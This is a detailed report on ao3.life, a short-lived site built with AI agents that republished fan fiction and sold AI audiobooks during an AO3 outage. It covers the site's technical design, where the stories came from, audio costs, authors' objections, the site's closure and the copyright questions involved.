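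A conventional scraper follows fixed rules written for one website's layout. That works for AO3, where every story page has the same structure, but not for thousands of folders that readers had organized in their own ways. One might hold EPUBs sorted by fandom, and another PDFs with unhelpful names. An AI agent can work out what a folder contains and write a few lines of code to process it, which is presumably why Ganesh used agents.

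He then converted the files to EPUB where possible. An EPUB is a compressed bundle of web pages with a small file that lists the title, author and other details, so one program could handle all the converted stories. Files readers had downloaded from AO3 would have been easy to handle, because AO3 puts the author, tags and web address at the start of each one, but a Google Docs draft might not have a title.

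Ganesh uploaded the books to an S3 server. S3 is Amazon's system for storing files online, and other companies offer compatible versions. He kept hitting a limit on how fast he could upload files, so he combined the EPUBs into archives, single files that each held 200 to 300 books. At 250 books per archive, a million books need 4,000 uploads instead of a million.

To let readers download one story instead of all 250 in an archive, Ganesh used range requests, a standard web feature that lets a browser request only part of a file. The site needs a record of where each book begins and ends. If a story takes up 400,000 bytes starting at byte 48,000,000, the browser requests bytes 48,000,000 to 48,399,999, and the reader gets a normal EPUB. Ganesh compared the archives to sprite sheets, which are large images that game developers fill with many small pictures so that a program can load one file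 and show one picture at a time.

To make the stories searchable, he extracted titles, tags, summaries and other details from the EPUBs and put them into Meilisearch, a free search engine. This index was arguably the most important part of the site. The drives held many of the same stories, but readers had to know which folder to open. On ao3.life they could search by fandom or pairing, much as on AO3, and authors could quickly check whether their own work was there.

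The web pages ran on SvelteKit, a toolkit for building websites. Ganesh kept two copies of the site, a setup developers call blue-green, and a program called nginx sent visitors to the active copy. Developers normally use this setup to update a site without interruption, by installing the new version on the idle copy and then switching to it. ao3.life had 126,592 visitors in its first 24 hours, and as traffic rose, the active copy sometimes went down. nginx then switched to the other copy, and visitors saw a message that the site was updating. Switching gives the failed copy a chance to restart, but it doesn't double the site's capacity, because only one copy serves visitors at a time.

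### How removals worked

The homepage told authors to email the site to have a story removed. Reports differ on how authors had to prove their identity. Cole quotes an instruction to leave a note on the author's AO3 profile, which nobody could do while AO3 was offline. According to Parrish, authors had to write from the email address tied to their AO3 account. Ganesh couldn't have checked that without AO3's user records. His description of the removal process doesn't mention an identity check, so he may have dropped the requirement.

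Requests arrived at more than one a minute on average, and he automated the work. A program searched each email for usernames, links and work numbers using regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. Links to AO3 stories are easy to match this way because they contain the site's address, the word "works" and a number. When a request was unclear, AI agents read it and worked out which stories the author meant. The agents then deleted the matching entries from the search index, the storage and the site.

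This design was sensible for one person with thousands of emails to answer, but it could only work if the email and the stored copy shared an identifying detail, and often they wouldn't. An AO3 account can have several pen names, so a search for one could miss stories posted under another. An old copy might carry a username that the author had since changed. Drafts, which many authors would least want strangers to read, were probably the hardest to find, because a Google Docs file may contain neither a username nor an AO3 work number.

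The same story could also have appeared on the site more than once. If the agents had picked it up from a dataset and two drives, deleting one entry would have left the others. Agents still collecting stories could also have brought a removed one back from a new folder. Ganesh doesn't mention a check for duplicates or a list of works to keep out.

Packing the books together also made deletion harder, because S3 doesn't let users delete part of a stored file. To remove one book completely, the agents would have had to build a new archive without it, upload it, and correct the recorded positions of the other books. Deleting the search entry is much quicker and hides the story from visitors, but the text stays in storage. Ganesh wrote that the agents removed works from both search and storage, but he didn't explain how they dealt with the archives.

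The process could also remove the wrong story. Some usernames are ordinary words, and an author might sign with a Tumblr name that belongs to someone else on AO3, or include a link to a friend's work. These mistakes would have mattered less than missing a story, since they only removed another unauthorised copy. The author of a missed story might have believed it was gone while strangers could still read it.

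### Where the stories came from

Wright reported that Ganesh used AI agents to scrape content from AO3. This can't be literally true if Ganesh's timeline is correct, because AO3 had been offline for about three days when he started. Domain registration dates are public, so it is easy to check when he registered the site, but that wouldn't show whether he had collected stories earlier. Most of the stories did originate on AO3, which may be all Wright meant.

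Parrish wrote on Monday, before the apology appeared, that the site seemed to have scraped a cached version of AO3, a copy of its pages saved elsewhere. This was a reasonable guess, because users were reporting older versions of their stories as well as deleted and private ones. The Wayback Machine is the most obvious possible source, although Burlingame (2026) noted in *AO3 Will Be Down For Weeks* that AO3 changes too often for such services to archive it meaningfully. Ganesh mentions the Wayback Machine only as something he saw readers using.

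According to Ganesh, the agents found links on X to shared drives, links to Google Docs, and datasets on Hugging Face and Kaggle, another website where people share data for machine learning. He later posted a list of more than 70,000 links and other sources. Cole and Prada also describe a search of the wider internet, but Cole quotes Ganesh's page and Prada seems to rely on it too, so neither independently confirms the search.

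His account seems broadly right, mainly because no single source could easily explain everything authors found. The table compares the possible sources with what authors reported.

| What authors found | Old datasets or saved web pages | Files shared by readers | Authors' Google Docs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated versions | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Deleted stories | Yes, if public when copied | Yes, if a reader had saved them | Possibly |
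| Locked stories | Only if the author locked them later | Yes, if a logged-in reader had saved them | Possibly |
| Drafts | No | Unlikely | Yes |

The locked stories are the hardest to trace. The writer whom Cole quoted had locked all of her or his stories and still found every one on ao3.life. Logged-in readers could have downloaded them and put them in a drive, but only if together they had saved the full set. It seems more likely that someone copied the stories in bulk while they were still public. nyuuzyou made a bulk copy of public stories in spring 2025, and Fanlore records that many users locked their work afterwards. Cole doesn't report when this writer locked the stories. If ao3.life had a chapter that an author added after locking a story, that chapter couldn't have come from the 2025 dataset, and someone with an account probably saved it.

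It's unclear which old dataset supplied the site's oldest stories. The one that nyuuzyou posted would have included many of them, but it was only about 18 months old, while Ganesh described his as "from years ago". His dataset may instead have been derived from Common Crawl, in which OTW had found AO3 material by December 2022.

The catalogue of AO3 works that yrtsk posted could have supplied only details such as tags. Some of the details on ao3.life probably came from a dataset. Ganesh told a Reddit user that the kudos and similar information came from his sources, and files downloaded from AO3 don't normally include a kudos count.

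He thought the drafts had probably come from the shared drives and Google Docs links, which is plausible. Ren, the writer with the long Pokémon story, told Cole that she had seen other authors post links to their Google Docs during the outage, but that her own draft files "aren't exactly presentable". Google lets a document's owner open it to anyone who has the link, so once that link is posted publicly, an AI agent can open the document as easily as a reader can. If the link leads to a folder, the agent can usually open everything inside.

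A leak from AO3 itself would be a more alarming explanation. The archive had just had a security incident, and drafts saved there are private, so stolen data could account for both the drafts and the locked stories. Ganesh denied any connection with "anyone that breached AO3", and the outdated and deleted stories on his site support that denial. Someone who copied the archive's database in late October would have had the current version of each story, and probably few of the deleted ones. A draft that had existed only on AO3 would be strong evidence of a leak. Ganesh's FAQ includes an author's question about how drafts got onto the site, but not where the author had kept them.

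Ganesh's list of links might settle some of these questions if it shows where each story came from. But publishing the links in one place also created a new problem, since many of them, he acknowledged, led to drafts.

The number of works on the site is also unknown. Its homepage carried the words "It's all here", but Ganesh gave no total. The number of links is a poor guide, because one link could lead to a single chapter, a folder of several thousand stories or a dataset of millions. The site had more than 12 million works, about two thirds of AO3, if he loaded all of nyuuzyou's dataset, but it may have had far fewer if his old dataset was a small one. The trouble with upload limits suggests a large collection, but he didn't say how many archives he filled.

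### What the AI agents changed

One person could already copy a large website before AI agents existed, since a simple program can go through AO3's numbered works in order. The agents made it quick to gather stories in many formats from thousands of unrelated places. Spending one minute on each of the 70,000 links would have taken a person almost 1,170 hours, or nearly seven months of full-time work. Readers had already done some of the searching by compiling lists of drives, but someone still had to open the folders and sort the files.

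Prada refers to a "team" behind the site, but Ganesh wrote that he did it all himself. Without the agents, he would probably have needed a team or several weeks. AO3 was back after 17 days, so a substitute that took a month to build would have had few visitors. Ganesh put the cost of running the site at under $200, although it isn't clear whether that includes the agents. Because he used free software, he didn't have to write a search engine or a web server.

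Working this way also left him with little idea of what he was publishing. He wrote that he was "not cognizant" of the drafts, and he added "I believe" when he named Hugging Face and Kaggle as places where the agents had found datasets. People collecting the files by hand would have had to open them, and someone would probably have noticed that a half-finished chapter wasn't meant for strangers.

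## The AI audiobooks and the offer to pay authors

Visitors to ao3.life could read stories on the site or download them as EPUBs for free. AO3 offers both when it is online, so the audiobooks were the only real addition. According to Cole, the homepage invited people to let the site "read to you when your eyes get tired". The first three minutes of each audiobook were free, but listeners had to pay to hear more. No price appears in the reports by Cole, Wright or Parrish, or in Ganesh's apology.

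Three minutes covers about 450 words at an ordinary reading pace of 150 words a minute. That would be enough for a whole drabble, a story of exactly 100 words, but only for the opening of most other stories.

Ganesh gave no total for the catalogue, but *What sites are scraping AO3 stories?* (Bartolome, 2026) cites a Fanlore count of 15,831,236 works by 2 November. That would be about 84% of AO3's October total, though the count may include duplicates. Ganesh can't have recorded them all in advance, because even at 1,000 words each they would make about 200 years of audio. The software almost certainly produced each recording when a visitor asked for it.

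### From EPUB to audiobook

Ganesh's technical breakdown leaves out the audio, so outsiders can't tell which voice system he used or whether he paid for one. Usually, a program follows the EPUB's list of pages in reading order, strips out the formatting and cuts the text into pieces short enough for the voice model. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, limits some of its models to 5,000 characters at a time. A 100,000-word story has about 560,000 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, so it would need at least 112 pieces. The model, trained on recordings to pronounce written words, turns each piece into audio, and the program joins the audio into chapters.

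An author can make an AI audiobook with existing software. A guest on The Creative Penn (2025), a podcast for independent authors, described uploading an EPUB to ElevenLabs Studio, which converts the book paragraph by paragraph.

These systems tend to have more trouble with fiction than with news articles. A model has to infer the pronunciation of an unfamiliar name from its spelling, and fan fiction is full of invented names from fantasy novels and games. If the model handles each piece of text separately, it may pronounce the same name differently in the next chapter. It can also mispronounce ordinary words such as "tear", which sounds different when it means crying and when it means ripping. An author who listens to the recording can respell a name until the model pronounces it correctly, but on ao3.life the buyer was probably the first person to hear the recording.

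Dialogue is harder because a basic text-to-speech system reads a whole conversation in one voice, where a good human narrator would give each character a distinct one. Listeners can lose track of who is speaking once the writer stops adding "he said". Some newer products, including one ElevenLabs model, can use several voices in a dialogue. LyricWinter, a web app that accepts AO3 links, offers a different AI voice for each character. The software then has to work out who says each line, which can be difficult in a romance between two men, where "he" could be either of them. It also has to recognise that "Jim", "Kirk" and "the captain" are the same person.

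Tone depends on understanding the scene, since a character who says "I'm fine" may be furious. Kristein Atherton, who has narrated over 400 audiobooks for Amazon's Audible, told The Guardian that AI can't replicate a sudden crack in the voice or wry comic timing (reported in Landymore, 2025, *Even Audiobooks Aren't Safe From AI Slop*). Voice models have become more controllable since then. ElevenLabs now sells one called v4 that lets users add tags to control the delivery, so a careful producer can fix a line that sounds flat. But a person or another AI model still has to notice the problem and choose the tag.

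### What a long story costs to narrate

At 150 words a minute, a 100,000-word story lasts about 11 hours. The table gives the cost of narrating it once at the rates in Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* and ElevenLabs' price list.

| Company | Voice model | Published price | Cost of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | WaveNet | $4 per million characters | $2.24 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | $9 per million audio tokens | About $9 |
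| Google | Chirp 3: HD | $30 per million characters | $16.80 |
| ElevenLabs | v4 Turbo | $0.04 per thousand characters | $22.40 |
| ElevenLabs | v4 | $0.08 per thousand characters | $44.80 |

Google charges for Gemini mainly by the length of the recording, at 25 tokens per second of sound, and will double that price in January 2027. It also gives customers 4 million free characters a month on WaveNet and 1 million on Chirp, so making a single audiobook with either would be free. Ganesh may instead have used a free voice model that runs on a personal computer.

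### The 91% share and how to claim it

On a page titled "Authors get paid here", Ganesh promised writers 91% of the money from their audiobooks and kept 9% for "narration and processing". Cole describes this as a share of profits and Wright as a share of revenue. Revenue makes more sense, because the 9% was supposed to cover costs, which would already have been deducted from profits.

If he was paying for a commercial voice, his 9% would rarely have covered the cost of narrating a long story. With WaveNet, the cheapest in the table, he would have had to charge about $25 for the 100,000-word story to recover the $2.24 cost from one sale. With Chirp, he would have had to charge $187. A 5,000-word story would have been affordable, costing about 11 cents to narrate with WaveNet. He could have sold the same recording more than once, but with so few sales that can't have helped much.

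Writers didn't need an account on ao3.life to earn money, and Ganesh promised to hold their share "indefinitely" until they collected it. So a writer who had never heard of the site could have money waiting there from a sale they had never agreed to. Ganesh later called the plan "not very thought out" and "a scrappy attempt at not wanting to screw authors over". He wrote that authors got in touch, but didn't say whether he paid any of them.

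To collect the money, authors had to prove their identity the same way as those who wanted a story removed, by emailing from the address tied to their AO3 account or leaving a note on their AO3 profile.

Sending the email was risky because it could have given a stranger both the author's pseudonym and real name. Moderators of the AO3 forum on Reddit told members not to send it, and some users thought the whole site was a phishing scheme. Ganesh replied that he hadn't asked for any personal data and that emails are a normal part of removing a work. The second point is fair, but an email address is personal data. He would probably also have needed bank or other payment details to pay an author, and those usually include a legal name.

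A weak identity check also matters more for payments than for removals, because an impostor could have taken the author's earnings instead of just getting an unauthorised copy removed.

Accepting the money probably wouldn't have broken AO3's rules, which govern what people do on AO3. But AO3 bans commercial activity, so an author couldn't have told readers there about the paid audiobook.

### Did the server costs explain the charge?

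Ganesh wrote that he charged for audiobooks to keep the site running. "I doubt anyone knows how expensive it is to run a server like this," he said, adding that visitors had used terabytes of bandwidth. Weitzman had also cited costs to explain Word-Stream's charges, but he meant the cost of making the audio. Later in the same apology, replying to a Reddit user, Ganesh said that running the site had cost under $200 in all and "wasn't an insane amount of money". That is less than a sixth of a cent for each of the 126,592 visitors.

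He sold about 11 audiobooks, or one for every 11,500 visitors, and received more than 180 removal requests for each sale. For his 9% share to reach $200, he would have needed $2,222 in sales, or about $202 per audiobook. At $10 per audiobook, his share would have been $9.90.

The audio also added to his costs. Narrating eleven stories of 100,000 words each would have cost between $25 and $493 at the prices in the table, before any free allowance. He also had to provide the free samples. If every visitor had played a different three-minute sample, the samples would have cost almost $1,300 even at WaveNet's price. Since his total bill was under $200, either few people pressed play or he found a very cheap way to make the recordings.

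His explanation could still be sincere. He may not have known how large the bill would be when he set up the charge, and OTW expected AO3 to be down for two to four weeks. At $200 a day, four weeks would have cost $5,600, a lot of money for a 17-year-old. Running a large archive properly costs far more. AO3's donation-funded budget for 2025 was about $669,000, including $450,000 for new servers.

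But the audiobooks were a poor way to raise even $5,600, because with a 9% share he would have needed more than $62,000 in sales. He offered to give away nearly all the income, which is odd if his main aim was to pay for the server, and which makes it hard to believe that he expected to get rich. The most likely explanation seems to be his own, that the project was rushed, and he probably hadn't done the arithmetic.

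Visitors had little reason to buy the audiobooks, because the EPUB was free and many phones and reading apps can read text aloud at no charge. A buyer was paying for a nicer voice or for convenience. Many visitors were presumably writers looking for their own work, who were the least likely to buy.

### AI narration with and without permission

Many authors choose to use AI narration. According to Publishers Weekly, ElevenLabs will convert an author's e-book for free and offer the audiobook on its listening platform. The author gets 60% of direct sales and 20 cents for every hour streamed, so a listener who finishes an 11-hour book earns its author $2.20. ao3.life offered a larger share, 91%. Authors who want to choose the voices and add music or sound effects typically spend $100 to $200 on an audiobook, and a third service provides human producers to direct and check the work.

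Audible is a much bigger market. It introduced an AI "virtual voice" for self-published authors in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 60,000 titles narrated this way, according to Bloomberg figures that Landymore cites. It then offered selected publishers a choice of over 100 AI voices. Smaller publishers have tried the technology too. *Experimenting with Audio*, by Open Book Publishers, explains that some of the publisher's authors record their own books, but this takes time and doesn't appeal to everyone, so the publisher uses AI to meet the demand for audio.

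Many people in the trade object to AI narration even when the author or publisher has agreed to it. The translator Frank Wynne told The Guardian that nobody uses AI for audiobooks because it is better, only because it is cheaper. *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* (Weber, 2026) reports that voice actors also worry about losing skilled work, which an author's permission does not prevent, and about companies cloning their voices.

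People also post AI readings of books on YouTube without permission. Gizmodo's *John Grisham’s New Legal Drama Is a Real Life Fight*, citing The New York Times, describes one such reading of Grisham's novel *The Widow*. The narration accompanied 13 hours of AI-generated holiday footage, and 80,000 people listened, although an official audiobook with a human narrator was available. Grisham accused YouTube of being "complicit", saying it knew about the video and wouldn't stop it. YouTube replied that it had received no takedown request and doesn't proactively police copyright.

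YouTube's Content ID system scans videos for copyrighted material, but it is poor at finding AI audiobooks. A synthetic reading has a different sound wave from the publisher's recording, and the uploader can change a few words of the text without most listeners noticing. Content ID would be even less able to protect fan fiction writers, because most of their stories have no recording to compare with an upload.

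Grisham complained about people who profit from his work "in any format", so he would presumably also object to a pirated human reading. Much of the anger at ao3.life was likewise about people profiting from writers' work, whatever the format. Selling a professional actor's recordings without asking the writers would still have ignored their wishes, and AO3 requires permission even for a free podfic. The Etsy sellers had also angered fan fiction writers, though they sold printed books rather than AI narration.

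The objection to AI voices would remain even if every writer had signed up. The concern about replacing paid narrators applies less to fan fiction than to commercial publishing, because few fan stories would ever have had one. The complaint about quality still applies, and so does the fear that synthetic readings might crowd out podfic. Some of ao3.life's critics held both objections.

Fans are more divided when software reads a story to one listener. In May 2024, lore.fm, an app advertised as "Audible for AO3", produced an audio stream from a link that the user pasted in. According to Fanlore, reactions on TikTok and Reddit were mixed, and some fans welcomed easier access to audio. Listeners may see little difference between such an app and a phone's read-aloud function, which people use without asking an author's permission. ao3.life went much further by selling the recordings to the public,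 alongside copies of stories that their authors had locked or deleted.

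## The authors' response and the closure, 1 to 3 November 2026

Fan fiction writers discovered ao3.life in less than a day, and by Monday afternoon the games site Kotaku was warning people about it. Prosecraft had run for six years before many authors objected. The outage helps explain the speed. Fans were online looking for news of AO3 and for something to read, and many were already arguing about the shared drives. Lowe, the fan studies scholar, told Minkel that the "celerity" of events during the outage amazed her, though maybe it shouldn't have, because fandom "never sleeps".

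| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 1 November, probably evening | Ganesh opens ao3.life |
| Sunday night and Monday | Writers post screenshots and warnings on Tumblr, Bluesky and Reddit |
| Monday 2 November, 4:30 p.m. | Kotaku publishes Parrish's warning while the site is still running |
| Monday evening | Ganesh closes the site |
| Tuesday 3 November, 3:49 a.m. | 404 Media publishes Cole's report, which quotes the apology |
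| Tuesday 3 November, 4:30 p.m. | Gizmodo publishes Wright's report |

The opening time is an estimate. Wright wrote that the site launched on Sunday and lasted "twenty-four hours or so", and Cole put the closure on Monday evening, which suggests a launch on Sunday evening in the US. Prada wrote on Friday that the site disappeared "within days", but the two reports from Tuesday are more precise and closer to the event.

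The reports don't give times for the social media posts, so it's hard to say where the alarm started. A Tumblr user shared a screenshot of the homepage and complained that the site was "selling all of your fic". A writer on Bluesky reported finding stories on the site that the archive lock should have protected. Much of the discussion on Reddit took place in a single thread on the AO3 forum, where a moderator posted a message from OTW and the angry commenter whom Wright quoted also wrote. Ganesh later linked to the thread from his apology and answered commenters.

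### What the writers objected to

Ganesh had expected some authors to object. According to Cole, he wrote at the bottom of the homepage that "Every work belongs to its author" and promised to remove any story whose author emailed him. This opt-out policy was hard to reconcile with his statement about ownership, since an owner would normally expect to be asked before a stranger publishes the work.

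The complaint on Tumblr about "selling" was a little imprecise, because visitors could read the stories for free and paid only for the audio. Writers who had given their work away so that nobody would sell it probably didn't care much about the difference. Ganesh mentioned, "if it's any consolation", that he had made about 11 sales. That might reassure someone who feared that a stranger was getting rich, but not a writer who objected to any sale.

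Dropping the audiobooks probably wouldn't have ended the anger, because authors were also upset about the Google Drives, where readers gave the files away. The lack of consent seems to have been the more basic problem, and the price made it worse.

Parrish also objected to the use of AO3's name. The homepage wording made the name more misleading. In the screenshot that Wright quotes, Ganesh told visitors to relax because everything was there, and described the site as "The Archive of Our Own, saved before it can slip away". Cole quotes a slightly different version, so Ganesh may have reworded it during the day. A visitor could easily have taken either version to mean that AO3 was in danger of vanishing and that ao3.life was an official rescue, though OTW had said on 30 October that no stories were lost. After closing the site, Ganesh wrote that he had no affiliation with AO3 or OTW.

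Loss of control was a more personal complaint. The apology includes a short FAQ, in which one author asks how their drafts ended up on the site and another asks how Ganesh had a story "from 10 years ago". Many authors also found stories they had since deleted, locked or rewritten. These cases seem worse than the copying of a public story, whose author has at least agreed to let strangers read it on AO3. Authors withdraw that permission when they delete or lock a story, and they never gave it for a draft.

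The Reddit commenter whom Wright quoted was also angry about AI, accusing Ganesh of having fed authors' "actual hard work and art" to an "IP eating, copyright destroying machine" and calling it disturbing that anyone could see this as positive. AI models did process the stories, because the agents had to open files to sort them and a text-to-speech model has to process every word it reads aloud. But neither step trains a model, and nobody has published evidence that anyone trained one on ao3.life's collection. Writers couldn't rule out training, because Ganesh didn't name the AI services he used, and companies differ in whether they keep the text customers send them.

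### The phishing accusation

Parrish accused ao3.life of attempting phishing and doxxing. Phishing means tricking people into handing over sensitive information such as passwords, usually by posing as an organisation they trust. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as the real name behind a pseudonym. Parrish credited the accusation to "many users on social media" but repeated it as fact. Parrish also responded to the instruction to email the site from an AO3-linked address, writing, "For the love of the omegaverse, do not do this." The omegaverse is a popular genre of fan fiction.

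Wright called the AO3 forum moderators' warning against sending the email emphatic. The warning made sense whatever Ganesh intended, because authors could not have known on Monday who ran the site or what would happen to the email.

Suspicion was reasonable, because phishing schemes often combine a familiar name with a recent scare and a promised payment. OTW had announced a security incident and couldn't rule out the theft of its users' email addresses. Three days later, a stranger using AO3's name asked for those same addresses and offered money.

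Ganesh was indignant about the accusation and asked one Reddit user, "Do you guys know what phishing is?" He has a point, since none of the reports describes him asking for passwords or imitating AO3's login page.

The site's design also counts against the accusation. Ganesh had built a working library with a search engine and downloads, which is far more than he needed to collect email addresses. A phisher would have wanted to keep the site open. At least one removal request also worked. Avery, the *Heated Rivalry* writer, emailed ao3.life and her stories came down, according to Reed's summary of her interview with Wired. That is only one author, though, and Ganesh could have removed her stories and still kept her address.

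Nobody has published evidence that Ganesh or anyone else misused the addresses. Misuse would be hard to detect, though, because an author who gets a suspicious email months later can't easily tell who leaked the address. Ganesh didn't say in the apology whether he had deleted the messages. Based on what is publicly known, Kotaku's accusation went too far, but its advice was sound.

Emailing Ganesh was the main way to get a story removed, so an author who heeded the moderators' warning had to leave the copies up and hope that someone else would get the site closed. Writing from a new address without a real name would have been safer. That would have broken the rule Parrish described, but Ganesh couldn't enforce the rule, so the request might well have worked.

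### The removal requests and OTW's response

More than 2,000 removal requests arrived in about 24 hours, an average of roughly 83 an hour. There was one request for every 63 visitors. The pace was probably uneven, since few authors would have known about the site in its first hours.

It is unclear whether Ganesh was counting the requests he received or those he carried out, because he wrote that he had "facilitated" them. Cole took the number to mean requests received. If Ganesh meant completed removals, more requests may have been pending when he closed the site. Cole's headline calls them "takedown notices", but many may have been ordinary emails that didn't meet the legal requirements for one.

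The figure also doesn't measure how many authors complained or how many stories they wanted removed, since one person could write twice and one email could cover everything a writer had ever posted. It is probably too low as a measure of opposition, because some authors stayed away on the moderators' advice and others never heard of the site.

Even so many requests could have removed only a small part of the collection. If each had covered 50 stories, a generous estimate, they would have removed 100,000 in total. By Fanlore's count, ao3.life had 15.8 million works, so more than 99% would have remained. Emptying the site at that rate would have taken more than five months. An author acting alone could perhaps have had her own stories removed, but the rest would have stayed up unless Ganesh closed the site or someone forced him to.

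Many people turned to OTW for help. It told those who reported ao3.life that it was aware of the site and taking action, and asked them to be patient because "the legal system is much slower than online life". A moderator posted the reply on Reddit, and Parrish quoted it on Monday afternoon. According to Parrish, OTW was trying to get the site taken down, but OTW didn't specify how in its reply.

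OTW's plea for patience was realistic. A lawyer would first have to find out who ran the site or which company hosted it, then write to them and wait for an answer. ao3.life lasted only about a day, which left little time for this. The OTW volunteers were also dealing with the worst outage in AO3's history. But the message was probably little comfort to an author who had just found her deleted stories on a stranger's website.

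### What Ganesh admitted and how he defended himself

The apology is a short letter followed by the FAQ, 19 replies to Reddit comments and the technical breakdown. Ganesh printed the commenters' usernames and his answers but not their comments, so readers have to guess some of the questions. He told one person, "Nope, not a russian crime syndicate", and assured two others that no company was behind the site. Someone apparently asked whether he was serious, and he answered that he was "completely serious, and super sorry!"

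He admitted that he had hurt many authors, had rushed into the project, and hadn't understood "the nuances of fanfics and their legality". Seven of the 19 replies contain the word "sorry". He wrote "Gone forever" to a user who seemed to be asking whether the site would return.

He said he had meant well, that he liked to read and thought he was helping. He pointed to the revenue share, his quick handling of removal requests and the closure as evidence that he never wanted to hurt authors. He signed the letter as someone who "thought they were doing something good".

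This is mostly believable. The 91% offer makes greed an unlikely motive, and Avery's experience suggests he honoured some requests. It is less believable that he had no idea authors might mind. He told one user "It never occurred to me otherwise", apparently when asked what he had been thinking, but his homepage already had an address for authors who wanted their work removed. He seems to have expected a few objections and badly misjudged how many there would be.

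Some passages undercut the apology. Ganesh complained that people on Reddit and X "were really mean", while there was "a lot of love on other channels". He ended by saying that the project had been "really fun" and that the urgency "made me feel really cool". Wright called the apology "hand-wringing" and, a few paragraphs later, apparently heartfelt. Both descriptions seem fair. Ganesh was at least candid about his enthusiasm, which a more polished statement would probably have left out. Prada was harsher, summing up Ganesh's attitude to the 11 sales as "so whatever" and ignoring his repeated apologies.

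A more serious problem is the update at the top of the page, where Ganesh linked to his list of sources in the same sentence that acknowledged the drafts. An apology to the authors should have come with an attempt to keep the drafts private, or at least a warning to their writers before he published the list. He may have meant the link as openness, since authors had been asking where he got their work.

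He also offered to help the community and invited people to email him at the address he had used for removal requests. He seemed to understand that authors who suspected phishing were unlikely to accept, and told one doubter that he wasn't lying but that "there's no way for me to prove it to you".

### The visitor poll

While ao3.life was online, Ganesh asked visitors whether the site made them happy. He reported 3,184 yes votes (49%) and 3,057 no votes (47%). At those percentages, there were about 6,500 answers, so around 260 people presumably chose a third option. About one visitor in 20 answered.

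The result can't show what authors thought, because Ganesh didn't separate them from readers. For example, the same totals could have come from 2,000 authors, 90% of whom voted no, and other voters who favoured the site by more than two to one. Readers who had just found a favourite story had an obvious reason to vote yes. Reed quotes Avery's explanation that authors were the most outspoken "because it's our work".

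The voters were also self-selected. Authors who had never heard of the site couldn't vote, and some who had must have stayed away in case it was a scam. Others may have visited only because they were angry. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

Even a better survey wouldn't have settled the dispute, since a reader's happiness doesn't give anyone permission to publish another person's story. But 47% unhappy is a terrible result for a site that offered free stories to people who badly missed them. To his credit, Ganesh didn't claim to have won the vote, and wrote that the result helped him realise he "wasn't doing the right thing".

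### Why the site closed

Cole's headline has authors "burying" the site in takedown notices, and Wright wrote that the "blowback" was so severe that its creator scrapped it. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend largely on Ganesh's own account of his reasons. He mentioned the number of people he had upset, the removal requests, the poll and a cease-and-desist demand, a letter that tells someone to stop doing something and usually threatens legal action.

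It seems clear that he closed the site himself. The apology appeared at ao3.life, so he still controlled the address. If the company that registered the domain had suspended it, visitors would probably have seen an error message. A hosting company could have cut him off, and he could then have put up a single page through another host, but nobody has reported this.

The removal requests didn't force him to close. His agents were handling them automatically, and he could have gone on deleting stories one author at a time, as Weitzman had offered to do. The requests probably mattered more because they showed him how many people were upset, with a new email from an unhappy author arriving every 43 seconds.

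Ganesh wrote only that the cease-and-desist demand "applies to individual works" but was "a sign that I was doing something wrong". He didn't say who had sent it, or when. His remark about individual works suggests that the complaint concerned particular stories, and that he could have satisfied it by removing them. He may have been answering a Reddit user who had raised the subject, in which case it isn't certain that he had received a letter.

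OTW's part is the hardest to judge. It said it was acting, but neither OTW nor Ganesh has said that OTW contacted him or his hosting company. If OTW sent the cease-and-desist letter, it may have done more than its message suggested. Otherwise, its main contribution was probably indirect, since a teenager reading the Reddit thread would have seen that a nonprofit with its own lawyers was acting against him.

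Public anger is the best supported explanation for the closure. In his most direct statement on the subject, Ganesh told a Reddit user that he closed the site because he had upset so many people so quickly. The timing also fits, because he faced the anger within hours and legal action usually takes much longer. He had little reason to keep the site open. It was a day old and had sold about 11 audiobooks, and most of any earnings were supposed to go to the people who were angry with him.

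Ganesh had an interest in telling the story this way, because a change of heart sounds better than fear of a lawsuit. He had just admitted to misunderstanding the legality of fan fiction, and may well have been frightened. He could also have had both motives. The requests, the insults and the legal threats all arrived within about a day, many of them from the same people, and he may not know himself which of them led him to close the site.

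## What copyright law offered the authors

Copyright law gave the authors a strong claim against ao3.life but few practical ways to benefit from it. No court has ruled on the site, so this section is a legal analysis that a judge might disagree with. US law matters most because OTW is American and the takedown notice originated in US law.

### What a fan fiction writer owns

A writer gets copyright in a story automatically by writing it down. In a post about apps that were republishing its users' stories, AO3 told writers that they own what they have added to the original work, but not its characters or settings. A writer who turns Captain Kirk into a barista owns her sentences and the customers she invents, but she doesn't own Kirk and can't stop anyone else from writing him as a barista.

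An author's copyright covers drafts. *Title 17—Copyrights*, the official text of US copyright law on govinfo, defines whatever has been written of an unfinished work as a work at that point. Authors also keep their copyright when they delete a story from AO3.

Most fan fiction is a derivative work, meaning a work based on an earlier one, like a translation or the film of a novel. Civic-source's *17 U.S.C. § 106* lists making derivative works among the exclusive rights of the original's copyright owner. A derivative work can have its own copyright, but under section 103, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §§ 103, 104, 105. Subject matter of copyright*, this doesn't cover any part that uses the earlier material unlawfully. Whether a fan can enforce her copyright may therefore depend on whether she was allowed to use a character such as Kirk.

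OTW holds that non-commercial fan fiction is fair use, and so lawful. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the new work takes, and the effect on the original's market. The first factor favours a free story that does something new with the characters, and so does the fourth, because people don't read such a story as a substitute for the original. *AO3 vs AI*, a post on the blog of Canada's Allard School of Law, reports OTW's view that fanworks are unlikely to infringe. It also cites the organisation's legal chair, Betsy Rosenblatt, who said that fan fiction qualifies for copyright even though its writers don't seek a profit.

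The contrary view is that fan fiction takes the most valuable part of the original, its characters, and that owners can license sequels and tie-in novels themselves. *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989) gives this view some support. A man had written an outline for a fourth *Rocky* film without permission, and he accused Sylvester Stallone of using it. A federal court in California held that the outline was an unauthorised derivative work and that no part of it had copyright protection. According to the congressional report on section 103, which Justia reproduces, the rule stops infringers from benefiting from their infringement but preserves protection for the parts of a work that do not use the borrowed material. This is of limited help to fan fiction writers, because the borrowed characters are in nearly every scene of most fan fiction.

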